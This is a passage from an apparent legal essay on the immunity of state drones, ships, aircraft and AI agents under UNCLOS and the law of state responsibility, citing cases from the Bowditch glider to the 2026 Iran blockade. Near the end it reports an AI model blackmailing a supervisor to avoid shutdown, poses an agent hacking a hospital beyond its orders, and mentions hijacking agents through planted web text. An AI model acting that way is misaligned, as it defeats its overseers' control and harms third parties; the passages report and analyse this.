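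China does not seem to have published an official position, though in 2016 it called the American glider a "device". SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a commentary posted on a Chinese think tank's website, accuses the United States of using the handbook to define contested terms to its own advantage. The complaint has some force, because one country's military manual does not bind other countries. But China may come to want the same protection, because a rule that let navies seize uncrewed craft would also expose its own. These include the Haiyan, a submersible drone that Schmitt and Goddard say can dive to 1,000 metres and operate for a month.

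### What the warship label changes

In peacetime, the label makes little difference to whether another state may stop or search a craft. It mainly affects what the owner may do with the craft in war.

| Matter | Warship | Other government ship on non-commercial service | State craft that is not a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign boarding or seizure on the high seas in peacetime | Forbidden | Forbidden | Disputed |
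| Peacetime policing, such as seizing pirate ships | Allowed | Allowed if clearly marked and authorised | No right of its own |
| Capturing merchant ships or enforcing a blockade in war | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed, though a warship may use it as equipment |
| Immunity from an enemy's attack or capture in war | None | None | None |

Schmitt and Goddard found only one UNCLOS provision on immunity that names warships alone. It lets a coastal state order a warship out of its territorial sea for ignoring local rules, so it gives warships no extra protection. Other government ships can also stop and check suspicious ships, a power people associate with warships, if they are clearly marked and authorized to do so.

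In peacetime, whether the craft is a warship or a weapon may matter if someone attacks it. According to *From technology to law*, violence against a warship can amount to an armed attack, which entitles the flag state to use force in self-defence. Violence against a weapon would not in itself be an armed attack, although it could still be unlawful. The United States draws less of a distinction. According to the Lieber Institute, its handbook treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack and rejects the International Court of Justice's view that only the gravest uses qualify.

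The warship label matters much more in war, because only warships have belligerent rights, the legal powers of a warring state at sea. According to the Commander's Handbook, these include the rights to search and divert enemy and neutral ships, to capture ships and to enforce a blockade. In the American view, a drone that will take part in hostilities must either be a warship itself or be launched from one, in which case it acts as an extension of that ship. The handbook also requires military personnel to direct the exercise of these rights, whether or not the craft has a crew. *From technology to law* expresses doubt that a drone could search a merchant ship in practice, whatever its status. It adds that a state can attack with a drone without calling it a warship, just as it can with a torpedo.

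The United States therefore has a reason to want uncrewed warships that is unrelated to foreign inspection. It is building a mixed fleet of crewed and uncrewed craft, and it wants some of the uncrewed ones to fight independently. A navy that only wants to keep others from opening its survey drones can rely on Article 96 instead of warship status, provided that the drones are ships.

### State property and ships' equipment

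If a craft is not a ship, its owner has to look outside Articles 95 and 96 for a basis for immunity. Germany's naval manual, as Schmitt and Goddard describe it, recognises the immunity of uncrewed craft to the extent that a ship with immunity controls them. Schmitt and Goddard considered this rule clear. It makes sense, because without it a navy that could not board a survey ship could still seize its instruments once they were in the water. But the rule does not help a craft that an operator launches from a beach and controls from an office.

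The United States makes a broader claim. Under the Commander's Handbook, a small craft's status does not depend on what launched it, and the Navy's uncrewed systems are "in all cases" sovereign property and immune from foreign jurisdiction. The handbook treats this as part of a customary rule that protects all public property of a state from arrest, search and inspection, wherever the property is. Schmitt and Goddard considered the American position sound for state craft used only for non-commercial work. They called the immunity of state property "well-established, if poorly understood", and argued that UNCLOS is compatible with it because several of the convention's main provisions are subject to other rules of international law.

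This is the weakest part of the American case. Schmitt and Goddard's notes cite the 2004 United Nations convention on state immunity as reflecting the principle, but that convention binds courts, not foreign sailors who open a drone's casing. The notes also quote the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the convention's articles. The Commission found a "grey area" around the "hard core" of immunity where opinions and case law differ. The broader rule may well exist in customary law, but its supporters need to show that states accept it for objects at sea, and there are few incidents to draw on.

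Some lawyers give more weight to a craft's function for the state than to its type. *From technology to law* denies that uncrewed craft can be warships but accepts that they might be immune because of their "functional link" to the government, such as being part of the armed forces. Article 96 already depends partly on function, since it covers only non-commercial service. The rules for aircraft are an even better precedent. The handbook defines state aircraft as those a government operates exclusively for non-commercial purposes, and its definition of military aircraft includes those that a crew has merely "preprogrammed". American lawyers can therefore easily treat a pilotless military aircraft as immune.

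A functional reading avoids the odd result that a government could lose protection for a survey by taking its surveyors off the boat. But function is hard to judge from outside when navies and companies use the same hardware and an owner can change a drone's task by sending it new instructions. A captain deciding whether to leave a craft alone can at least see its size and shape.

### A glider, a large surface ship and an expendable sensor

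It is unclear whether a navy glider like the one China took is a ship. It navigates, but it carries no people or cargo and spends much of its time underwater. It is not a warship on the ordinary reading of Article 29. If it is a ship, Article 96 protects it, because it belongs to the government and does no commercial work. If it is not, the German rule could still have protected it if the *Bowditch* was directing it, because the handbook classes survey ships like the *Bowditch* as naval auxiliaries with full immunity. It is unclear whether the *Bowditch* or a station ashore was directing the glider. The broader American rule would cover it either way.

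The Sea Hunter, an American surface craft for tracking submarines, is a much easier case. Schmitt and Goddard describe a 40-metre trimaran that can operate for three months under human supervision and cover up to 10,000 nautical miles. It follows the rules of safe navigation and has as strong a claim to be a ship as any uncrewed craft. The United States could designate it a warship by giving it an officer and a remote crew, while Schmitt and Goddard would require sailors aboard. Both would agree that, as a government ship on non-commercial service, it is immune from boarding in peacetime whether or not it is a warship. The disagreement would matter if the Navy armed the craft with torpedoes and sent it to enforce a blockade.

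The hardest craft to protect is an expendable sensor, such as a buoy that an aircraft drops to listen for submarines and that nobody plans to collect. Articles 95 and 96 almost certainly do not apply, because the buoy drifts instead of navigating and has no master even in a loose sense. The German rule also fits poorly, because no ship controls the buoy after it lands. The remaining basis for protection is the immunity of state property. Under the handbook, sunken warships and other immune objects keep their status until the state formally gives up its title or abandons them. The United States could argue that a spent buoy is still its property, but a finder could reply that the navy abandoned it by dropping it into the sea with no plan to retrieve it. The finder's argument is stronger once the buoy has stopped transmitting.

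## Where protection ends: coastal waters, foreign airspace and armed conflict

Even when a craft clearly qualifies for immunity, its protection depends on where it is and whether its state is at war. It must follow the rules of passage near a foreign coast and needs permission to fly over foreign territory. In wartime, the enemy may capture or sink it.

### The territorial sea

The United Nations' *Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone*, a part of UNCLOS, requires innocent passage to be continuous and quick, and lets a ship stop only as part of ordinary navigation, in an emergency or to help others in danger. Article 19 lists activities that make passage non-innocent. They include gathering information that harms the coastal state's defence or security and doing research or surveys, both of which are ordinary work for a naval survey drone. They also include launching or picking up a military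 device, so a ship like the *Bowditch* would lose its right of passage by putting a glider into the water.

A drone could lawfully cross coastal waters if it did nothing but travel. This is hard to establish in practice because a self-steering drone needs cameras and radar to avoid collisions, and the same sensors can record a naval base on the shore. The coastal state cannot tell from a distance whether the drone is storing the images.

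Article 20 requires submarines and "other underwater vehicles" to travel on the surface and show their flag. The wording is broad enough to include drones. Because the article is among the rules for ships, it gives some support to the view that an underwater drone can be a ship. But a glider has no propeller, so it cannot travel on the surface under its own power. A navy that follows the rule must keep its gliders out of foreign territorial seas or carry them through aboard a ship. A submersible with a propeller, such as the Dive-LD, could comply if it had a flag or something equivalent to show.

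A coastal state cannot simply ban foreign ships that have no crew. Article 21 prevents it from applying its own rules on the design, construction, manning or equipment of foreign ships, unless those rules put generally accepted international ones into effect. The state could argue that existing treaties on crewing are generally accepted, but the IMO's new code for autonomous ships makes that argument harder.

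If a foreign warship breaks the coastal state's rules on passage and ignores a request to comply, Article 30 allows the coastal state to order it to leave immediately. Article 31 makes the flag state liable for any resulting loss or damage to the coastal state, whether the ship is a warship or another government ship on non-commercial service. Neither article mentions boarding or seizure. This arrangement works if a captain can receive the order and a known government can pay for the damage afterwards. A drone that is out of contact cannot receive the order, and its owner may not know that the order was given.

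Article 25 gives the coastal state a vaguer power to take the "necessary steps" to prevent passage that is not innocent. UNCLOS does not define these steps. Article 32 preserves the immunities of government ships, subject to exceptions in the rules for all ships, which include Article 25. A coastal state can therefore argue that a necessary step overrides immunity. Some states have used weapons. In 1982, a year after finding a Soviet submarine aground, Sweden dropped depth charges on what it believed were other intruders.

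The mildest effective way to stop a small drone is usually to tow it beyond the 12-mile limit or lift it out of the water. Because either step ends the passage, opening the casing is harder to justify as necessary unless there is reason to fear explosives. The coastal state's best counterargument is that the stored data are themselves the harm. If the drone has mapped the approaches to a harbour, returning it untouched gives its operator the survey. That argument seems right, but it justifies erasing the data better than it justifies reading them.

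The coastal state's powers shrink quickly farther out. In the contiguous zone, which may extend to 24 nautical miles, it can enforce its customs, tax, immigration and health laws, but the article that creates the zone does not include security. A foreign navy's drone 15 miles from the coast is therefore in nearly the same legal position as one 50 miles away.

Straits such as Hormuz have a separate rule called transit passage, which the bordering states may not suspend. Maritime powers generally read it as allowing submarines to stay submerged, because that is their normal way of travelling. Article 40 forbids research and surveys during transit without the bordering states' permission, so an underwater drone could pass through a strait but not map it.

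### The *ARA Libertad* in port

The leading modern decision on a warship in port concerns an Argentine navy training ship, the frigate *ARA Libertad*. Ghana had agreed in writing to her visit to Tema in October 2012, but after she arrived a Ghanaian court ordered her detained at the request of an investment fund trying to collect on Argentine bonds. On 7 November port officials tried to board her and move her to another berth by force.

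Argentina applied to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court in Hamburg that hears disputes under UNCLOS. Ghana argued that Article 32 concerns only the territorial sea and that a state has full authority over foreign vessels in its ports. It also said that Argentina could free the ship at any time by paying security to the Ghanaian courts. In *The “ARA Libertad” Case* (2012), the tribunal's judges unanimously ordered Ghana to release the ship immediately and unconditionally, and to make sure it could take on supplies. They found that a warship has immunity under general international law even in internal waters, which Ghana had not disputed. They added that using force to stop a warship from carrying out its duties is "a source of conflict that may endanger friendly relations among States".

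This was a provisional order, and the tribunal did not decide the merits. Two judges, Rüdiger Wolfrum and Jean-Pierre Cot, wrote separately that immunity in port comes from customary international law, not from UNCLOS. No final ruling followed, because the two governments settled in 2013 after Ghana's Supreme Court found that the lower court had wrongly detained the ship.

The *Libertad* order would be a strong precedent for an uncrewed warship that visits a port by invitation, but the navy would first have to show that the craft is a warship. The judges quoted the definition in Article 29, which requires a crew. A submersible that enters a harbour uninvited has a much weaker claim to immunity, because the *Libertad* had Ghana's written consent and Marshall's reasoning in *The Schooner Exchange* also rested on consent.

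### Ukraine's naval vessels

Russia's seizure of three Ukrainian naval vessels in November 2018 raises the same issue in a more hostile setting. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), which administers the case, the *Berdyansk*, the *Nikopol* and the *Yani Kapu* were sailing from Odesa through the Kerch Strait to Ukrainian ports in the Sea of Azov. Russian crews told them that Russia had temporarily closed its territorial sea near the strait. The Ukrainians gave up and turned away, but the Russians then ordered them to stop and, when they did not, seized the vessels and the servicemen on board. Russia opened a criminal case over an alleged illegal crossing of its border and kept the vessels as physical evidence.

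A state may temporarily close part of its territorial sea, but Article 25 requires that the closure be essential to its security, apply equally to all foreign ships and take effect only after publication. Even if Russia had met these conditions, its express power over a disobedient warship was to order it to leave, and these ships were already leaving. Calling a warship "evidence" also clearly helps a state that wants to examine it, since investigators normally search evidence.

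On 25 May 2019 the tribunal in Hamburg ordered Russia, by 19 votes to one, to release the three vessels and the 24 servicemen immediately. Russia had refused to attend the hearing. The servicemen went home in a prisoner exchange that September, and Russia gave the vessels back in November. Ukraine's navy complained that the Russians had stripped them of equipment, which Russia denied.

A separate arbitral tribunal has to decide whether Russia violated the vessels' immunity. Russia objected that the dispute concerned "military activities", which UNCLOS allows states to exclude from compulsory proceedings. In June 2022 the tribunal partly agreed, finding that the confrontation at sea was a military activity, at least at first, but that the events after the arrest were not. It postponed deciding exactly when the military activity ended and whether, as Russia argued, UNCLOS provides no immunity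 applicable to the case.

Eight years after the seizure, the tribunal has not issued an award on the merits. Two arbitrators left in March 2024 after Russia successfully challenged their impartiality. Russia withdrew from the case in August 2025, according to UNN's *Russia lost to Ukraine in court over the status of the Sea*. A hearing due in January 2026 was postponed because the arbitrator Russia had appointed resigned due to ill health, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Postponement of Hearing on the Merits* (2026). The hearing opened on 30 November, according to Militarnyi's *Final Hearings Begin in The Hague Regarding Russia’s Seizure of Ukrainian Ships* (2026).

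For drones, the 2022 award suggests that a navy can sometimes keep a seizure out of court by presenting it as a military activity, but may still have to answer for holding the craft afterwards. China has also excluded military activities from compulsory proceedings. If the United States had been a party to UNCLOS in 2016, it might have been able to challenge China's five-day detention of its glider, but not the seizure itself.

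### Foreign airspace

The right of innocent passage does not extend to aircraft (Hakapää, *Innocent Passage*, 2013). The main treaty on aircraft is the 1944 Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation. Most of it does not apply to state aircraft, which under Article 3 include aircraft in military, customs and police service. The same article forbids state aircraft from flying over or landing in another state's territory without that state's authorisation. Article 8 requires special authorisation for any flight without a pilot, but it mainly concerns civil drones because state aircraft fall outside most of the convention. A government drone still needs authorisation under Article 3.

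The convention does not set out what a state may do to a military intruder. Air forces normally try to identify the aircraft, intercept it and signal it to leave or land, and they use weapons only if that fails. In 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, states added Article 3 *bis*, under which they must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The article does not protect state aircraft, and its aim of protecting the people on board has little bearing on a drone.

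Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019. The two governments mainly argued about where the drone had been. Iran said it was in Iranian airspace, and the United States said it was over international waters. Destroying a state aircraft can be a defence of territory or an unlawful attack, depending on a few miles' difference in its position.

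### A fighter, a patrol plane and a balloon

Three governments have examined a foreign aircraft in peacetime and defended doing so.

On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew a MiG-25 fighter, one of the Soviet Union's most secret aircraft, to Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. Moscow said he had made an emergency landing and demanded the aircraft back. Japan answered that a military aircraft had entered its airspace illegally and that it had to investigate. It moved the fighter to an air base near Tokyo, where Japanese and American specialists took it apart and learned that it was heavier and less agile than Western analysts had thought. Japan returned it in crates in November.

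The United States was on the other side of the argument in 2001. On 1 April an American EP-3, a naval aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles from the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese military airfield without permission, and its 24 crew members tried to destroy their equipment and data before leaving the aircraft. American officials said the EP-3 had sovereign immunity and told China not to board it. China replied that it was entitled to investigate because the aircraft had entered its airspace and landed illegally. Chinese personnel searched the aircraft. China released the crew after 11 days, and in July it let the United States take the EP-3 home in pieces.

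American specialists had helped to dismantle a Soviet military aircraft, and 25 years later their government objected when China searched an American one. The cases differ in that the EP-3 was in distress, while Belenko chose to come to Japan. States have long given ships and aircraft in distress more protection than ordinary intruders. But Japan's reason for examining the MiG was that it had entered without permission, and China could give the same reason for searching the EP-3. If illegal entry removes an aircraft's immunity, the American objection in 2001 depends entirely on the EP-3's distress.

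In the third case, the owner did not claim military status. A large Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023, crossed Canada and drifted over the continental United States. China said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course, while the United States called it a surveillance balloon. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February about six nautical miles off South Carolina, still within American airspace. The Navy collected the wreckage and the FBI examined it. China protested that the United States had overreacted and insisted that the airship was Chinese property, but the United States refused to return the wreckage.

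By calling the balloon civilian, China could deny that it had sent a military aircraft over the United States and could object to the use of force. But it also gave up its best argument for immunity, because civil aircraft lack the special protection that military aircraft have. Nor did the label make the flight lawful, since a pilotless civil aircraft also needs permission to fly over another state. China's argument that the wind blew the balloon off course is stronger. An event outside a state's control can excuse what would otherwise be a violation, but it does not oblige the other state to leave the object alone.

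In June 2023 the Pentagon said that the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the United States, partly because of American countermeasures. That finding was somewhat favourable to China, and American officials probably could not have been confident of it without examining the wreckage.

No court ruled on any of these examinations. Together they suggest that immunity gives an uninvited aircraft little practical protection, and that the host state will inspect it before discussing the law.

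### Capture in wartime

In an armed conflict, each side may lawfully try to defeat the other's forces, which would be impossible if a rule protected enemy equipment from interference.

In an armed conflict, enemy warships are lawful targets because of their status as warships. According to Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues in the Conflict*, an attacker does not have to warn a ship it has identified as an enemy warship. The same is true of naval auxiliaries, including intelligence ships and the American vessels whose names begin with "USNS". A state at war with the United States could therefore lawfully sink the USNS *Bowditch*, which China could not lawfully interfere with in peacetime in 2016.

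For the same reason, the enemy may attack or capture a drone in wartime even if it is not a warship, since it is still military equipment. Kraska's *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law* quotes the usual definition of a military objective, which covers objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose "destruction, capture or neutralization" brings a definite military advantage. A company's drone could meet this definition while it surveys a minefield for a navy.

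A government that captures a merchant ship needs a prize court ruling to become its owner. Under the American Commander's Handbook, a captured warship belongs to the captor's government immediately, without a court ruling. The rule for other military equipment is similar. Iran therefore needed no ruling to keep the Dive-LD, but the United States would need one to keep Iranian tankers.

This rule applies even far from the main fighting. On 4 March 2026 an American submarine sank an Iranian frigate, the *IRIS Dena*, about 19 nautical miles off Sri Lanka as she returned home from a naval exercise in the Bay of Bengal. At least 87 sailors died. Critics called the attack illegal because the ship was not fighting and was far from the war. Kraska replies that neither fact matters, since an enemy warship is a lawful target anywhere outside neutral territory, and a neutral state's exclusive economic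 zone does not count as its territory. He leads the publication of the American naval handbook and is hardly a detached observer, but this is the ordinary rule, and it would apply equally to an American drone in the same waters.

But neither side may fight in the territorial waters of a neutral state. The Strait of Hormuz lies within the territorial seas of Iran and Oman. Iran may attack or capture American naval craft on its own side, but not on Oman's side if Oman is neutral. The Revolutionary Guards said they had captured the Dive-LD at the entrance to the strait, but did not say on which side.

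Neutral states keep their immunity in wartime. A warring navy may stop and search neutral merchant ships for contraband, goods that would help the enemy's forces. Just Security defines a merchant vessel as any vessel without sovereign immunity, so this power does not cover a neutral navy's ships. An Indian naval drone measuring currents in the Gulf should be safe from both Iran and the United States, unless it helps one of them, for example by reporting where the other's ships are. In practice, its safety depends on whether a crew hunting for mines can tell it from an enemy's drone.

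Neutrality also limits a warship's protection in port. A neutral state can have a right, and sometimes a duty, to hold a warring state's ship, although Ghana had no right to hold the *Libertad* over a debt. In 2026, India and Sri Lanka each interned an Iranian naval vessel, holding the ship and its crew to keep them out of the war.

### A blockade during a ceasefire

These rules depend on knowing whether there is a war, which was unclear in April 2026. The United States was observing a ceasefire with Iran when, on 13 April, it began a naval blockade of all Iranian ports. A blockade is an act of war and would normally end a ceasefire, as Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* points out. The United States held that the ceasefire and the blockade could both continue, while Iran called the blockade a violation.

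Three days later the United States claimed the right to stop and search ships anywhere outside neutral territory if they were Iranian, suspected of carrying contraband or under American Treasury sanctions. Just Security finds support in the law of naval warfare for capturing Iranian ships and taking contraband on its way to Iran's forces, but not for enforcing the sanctions, which are domestic law. On 21 April American forces boarded the *Tifani*, a tanker in the Bay of Bengal that was apparently carrying oil away from Iran. The Pentagon did not explain which power it was using. The ship may have had no valid nationality, which would have justified a much more limited check, even in peacetime.

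The same uncertainty affects drones. If the war continued through the ceasefire, the United States could search tankers, but Iran could also keep any American drone it captured. If the ceasefire restored peacetime rules, the drone would have been immune and the blockade unlawful. The United States therefore cannot consistently claim wartime powers over Iranian ships while claiming peacetime immunity for its own naval craft.

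The war probably continued during the truce, because a ceasefire ordinarily suspends the fighting without ending the conflict. A state that captured a drone during the truce might still breach the ceasefire, but that breach would not be a violation of immunity. The American attack on an Iranian naval harbour in July makes the captures that September easier to classify as acts of war.

### Permitted steps by place and situation

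The table applies to a state craft on government non-commercial service and assumes that it qualifies as a ship or state aircraft. It does not cover self-defence against an attack or intrusions into computer networks. Any state may observe or query the craft in every situation in the table.

| Place or situation | Stop or divert | Board or copy data | Keep | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High seas, exclusive economic zone and the airspace above them | No | No | No | No |
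| Territorial sea, innocent passage | No | No | No | No |
| Territorial sea, submerged or surveying | May order it out and take "necessary steps" | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed; last resort |
| Strait, in transit passage | No | No | No | No |
| Port, with the host's consent | No | No | No, except internment by a neutral in wartime | No |
| Port, without consent | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed; last resort |
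| Foreign airspace, with permission | Only under the terms of the permission | No | No | No |
| Foreign airspace, without permission | Yes | Disputed; hosts have done it | Disputed; hosts have done it | Last resort |
| Enemy's military craft in war, outside neutral territory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral state's craft in war | No, unless it helps the enemy | No, unless it helps the enemy | No, unless it helps the enemy | No, unless it helps the enemy |
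| Enemy's military craft during a ceasefire | Probably, unless the ceasefire forbids it | Probably, unless the ceasefire forbids it | Probably, unless the ceasefire forbids it | Usually forbidden by the ceasefire |

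## Showing that a system belongs to a state

An uncrewed craft's immunity depends on who owns or operates it and on what it is doing. An officer who meets one at sea often cannot tell either, and a network defender who finds an unfamiliar AI agent on a server has even less evidence.

### Marks, registers and radio calls

Warships must carry outward marks of their nationality, but UNCLOS sets no such condition for other government ships. An unmarked survey drone may therefore have complete immunity even though a stranger would have no way to tell. Marks stay readable when the power fails, which makes them useful on a lost drone, but anyone can paint them on. They may also suggest the wrong owner. The object that a fisherman caught near the Lombok Strait bore a shipbuilder's logo, which does not show who bought it.

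A register can link a hull number to an owner. Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires flag states to keep one, but it lets them leave out ships too small to be covered by generally accepted international rules, and many drones are very small. Satellites are better documented because a treaty in force since 1976 requires its parties to register what they launch.

Large commercial ships also broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Naval ships do not have to, and an AIS signal does not prove who is transmitting. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both ships were in port in Odesa. A submerged drone cannot use AIS, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater.

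The best evidence that a drone belongs to a state is a crewed ship nearby, because the ship is hard to fake and its crew can answer questions. In 2016 the *Bowditch* was close enough to its drone to undermine China's account of an "unidentified device". A radio call alone proves much less, since anyone with a transmitter can make one, but the caller can name a government for the other navy to contact. An operator on another continent may not call until the drone has stopped reporting its position.

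### The right of visit

On the high seas and in the exclusive economic zone, Article 110 of UNCLOS gives warships a "right of visit", a limited right to board a foreign ship and check its identity. The warship's captain needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it has the warship's own nationality despite flying a foreign flag or refusing to show one. The captain may then send an officer to check the ship's papers, and the officer may search further if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation.

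Lack of nationality is the obvious ground for intercepting a drone that does not identify itself, but a missing flag does not settle whether the drone belongs to a state. France sent a frigate to intercept the *Winner*, a ship it suspected of carrying drugs. It later told the European Court of Human Rights that Article 110 allowed the boarding because the ship had refused to show its flag. The court disagreed, noting that the frigate had sailed specifically to catch the *Winner*. By the same reasoning, a navy that has watched a known survey ship launch a drone cannot claim to suspect that the drone is stateless.

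Ships with complete immunity under Articles 95 and 96 are exempt from the right of visit. CCDCOE's *Law of the sea*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, therefore describes this right as a right to inspect foreign private vessels. The exemption is hard to apply to drones, because a captain may have to board one to find out whether boarding it is allowed.

Under a literal reading of Article 110, a captain who honestly mistakes an immune drone for a stateless one has still boarded a ship that was off limits, because the words "reasonable ground" apply to the five suspicions and not to the exemption. A more lenient reading would judge the captain by what a careful officer could have known. The compensation rule gives this reading some support, because an owner who sends out a craft with no marks, no transponder and nobody to answer for it has arguably justified the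 suspicion.

The softer reading seems better, but it should excuse only as much examination as is needed to resolve the doubt. Under Article 110, a warship checks a ship's papers before searching it. A drone has no papers aboard, so the nearest equivalent is to look for marks on the outside and ask the likely owners before opening the casing. A captain who finds a navy's serial number has learned what the visit was meant to establish and should not examine the drone further.

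The captain might prefer to query the drone's computer by radio. This would avoid lifting the drone out of the water but could expose far more data than looking at the hull. CCDCOE considers it unclear whether a navy may exercise the right of visit by cyber means. If the drone is not legally a ship, Article 110 neither permits nor forbids boarding it, and the dispute again depends on the immunity of state property.

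### When an agent exceeds its orders

Whether a state owns a system does not settle whether it is responsible for what the system does. A thief may be steering a navy's drone, and a state may be responsible for hackers whose equipment it never owned. The main rules on attribution are in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission wrote. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts treat many of them as customary law. In a 2021 statement that CCDCOE reproduces, Brazil treated the attribution rules as customary law and saw no special law for cyberspace that would displace them.

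Suppose an intelligence service tells an AI agent to monitor a foreign ministry's network. While looking for passwords, the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in a third country, though nobody told it to.

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's own, and an intelligence service is clearly an organ. Article 5 adds bodies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that may legally carry out cyber operations for the government. If either exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions while acting in its official capacity, its conduct still counts as the state's under Article 7. In the classic example, the *Caire* case, Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman who ran a boarding house, took him to their barracks and killed him. Mexico was responsible, even though the officers may have been defying orders, because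 they had used their position to commit the crime.

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Attribution in the Law of State Responsibility*, the lawyer Samuli Haataja applies these rules to software and finds that autonomy changes very little. In his view, attribution depends on whether the official who used the software appeared to act for the state, regardless of whether the software followed instructions. The hospital break-in would therefore be the state's conduct. It might not be if the official had secretly used the agent against a competitor of the family business. But Haataja expects outsiders could rarely tell the difference, because both operations would come from the same government servers.

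If the service hired a company with no governmental powers, Article 8 would apply instead. It covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, which Kubo Mačák reads as three independent standards. For control, the International Court of Justice requires "effective control" of the particular operation, so general support for the company is not enough. Article 7 does not extend to these contractors, so when one of them exceeds its instructions, the state is responsible only if the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission. The hospital break-in was probably incidental, since the agent was looking for a way into the ministry.

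Under Article 11, conduct that none of these rules cover still counts as the state's if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own", but approval alone is not enough. American officials told journalists that the United States was behind Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but Haataja cites two lawyers who think that even these statements would not have met the test.

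Haataja also argues that software cannot act outside its instructions, because it can only do what its programming allows. This fits Stuxnet, whose makers determined its behaviour in advance. It fits less well with Mayhem, another of his examples, which won an automated hacking contest run by an American military research agency in 2016. Mayhem's choices about which flaws to repair often surprised its developers. The argument is weaker still for AI agents that learn much of their behaviour in training. Just Security mentions Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down, which is hard to describe as following instructions. But Haataja's conclusion does not depend on this argument, because disobedience is no defence under Article 7.

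### Whether an act of state needs a human act

The commission's commentary on the articles requires every act of the state to "involve some action or omission by a human being". Lawyers disagree about what this requires when a system chooses its own actions.

Haataja regards the system as a tool. The people who programmed and launched it exercised their control in advance, so its operation still involves a human act even if it runs alone for months. He thinks a state could not avoid responsibility by giving its software legal personality, as it does with companies.

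Pacholska, writing about fully autonomous weapons, suggests that the system could count as an agent of the state. The International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts", and she finds nothing in that definition that excludes objects. The word "person" is an obvious difficulty, and the judges certainly had people in mind. Others object that treating machines as state agents would be new law.

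In *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes AI agents that refuse to breach a chosen treaty, Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss her argument. They point out that the commentary requires an act only to "involve" some human action, not to consist entirely of it, so configuring, launching or prompting the agent may be enough. They would then attribute the agent's conduct to the state because the agent depends completely on the state's computing power, or because the state can stop it at any moment. Both arguments are strong for an agent on a government's own servers and weaker for one that runs on a company's machines or has copied itself elsewhere.

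Under these positions, the same state is usually responsible, but the victim may have to prove different things. If the state's only act is launching the agent, the hospital's government has to show that the launch was unlawful, perhaps because the service ignored an obvious risk. If the agent's own conduct counts as the state's, proof of the break-in may be enough. The second approach is better for victims because they can examine the damage but not the decision to launch.

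Just Security is more pessimistic, writing that AI agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state" and that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. This is generally true of an agent that a company runs for its own purposes, but it seems wrong for one that a government runs, because the commission's articles require fault only if the rule that the state broke requires it. Foreseeability matters more when deciding whether the state broke a rule. For example, a duty to take reasonable care does not cover an accident that nobody could have anticipated.

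### Claiming immunity and accepting responsibility

A government that claims immunity for a drone also says that it owns or operates the drone, because the claim has no other basis. When the United States called its glider "a sovereign immune vessel", it could no longer deny that it had been surveying those waters. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice held that a state which asks a foreign court to stop proceedings because its organs are immune assumes responsibility for any wrongful act those organs committed. The case was about officials, but the reasoning applies equally to machines.

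After this admission, the owner can still deny that the drone did what the other side alleges, or that doing it was illegal. But it can hardly deny that it owned the drone, and ownership is often the hardest thing for an injured state to prove.

Deniable systems are therefore hard to protect. Even if an unmarked spy drone is legally immune, its owner must admit ownership to protest when another navy opens it. The finder runs some risk that an owner will come forward later, but an inspection that was reasonable at the time should not become wrongful because of a late claim.

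Holding a state responsible for any system it claims works fairly well against false flags. If a drone carries one state's marks but belongs to another, the first state has good reason to disown it, and would then have little basis for objecting to an inspection. The real owner could claim immunity only by admitting the deception. This works only if whoever finds the drone asks the first state about it before retaliating.

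A state might also falsely claim a smuggler's craft to prevent a search. Under Article 11 it could become responsible for the smuggling, which gives it a reason not to lie. The claim should not give the craft immunity, because adopting the conduct afterwards does not mean that the state owned or operated the craft at the time. To test the claim, the finder could ask for details that only the owner would know, such as a serial number inside the casing.

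A state can be responsible for what a contractor's craft does even if the craft has no immunity. If a company owns and operates a drone and sells the data to a navy, Article 96 may not apply, but the state could still be responsible under Article 8 for what its navy told the company to do. To claim immunity, the state would have to argue that the navy was the operator. That would come close to admitting effective control, which injured states usually struggle to prove.

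A government might also claim only part of what a contractor's system did. In Haataja's example, a company adds ransomware to a state's cyber weapon for its own profit, and that addition would not be the state's conduct. The government could claim the weapon and disown the ransomware without contradicting itself, but nobody could check its account without examining the program.

Hijacking is the hardest case. An attacker might steal an agent's credentials, or plant text on a web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction. The attacker then directs the agent, but it still belongs to the state that launched it. That state could therefore both claim immunity and deny responsibility, and might be right on both points. It might still be at fault for poor security, since, according to Just Security, states arguably have a duty to guard against the misuse of AI agents on their territory. A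 state could also falsely claim hijacking to avoid blame. It is likely to hold the logs that would confirm a hijacking, and the victim has good reason to doubt the claim if the state refuses to share them.

### Identifiers for AI agents

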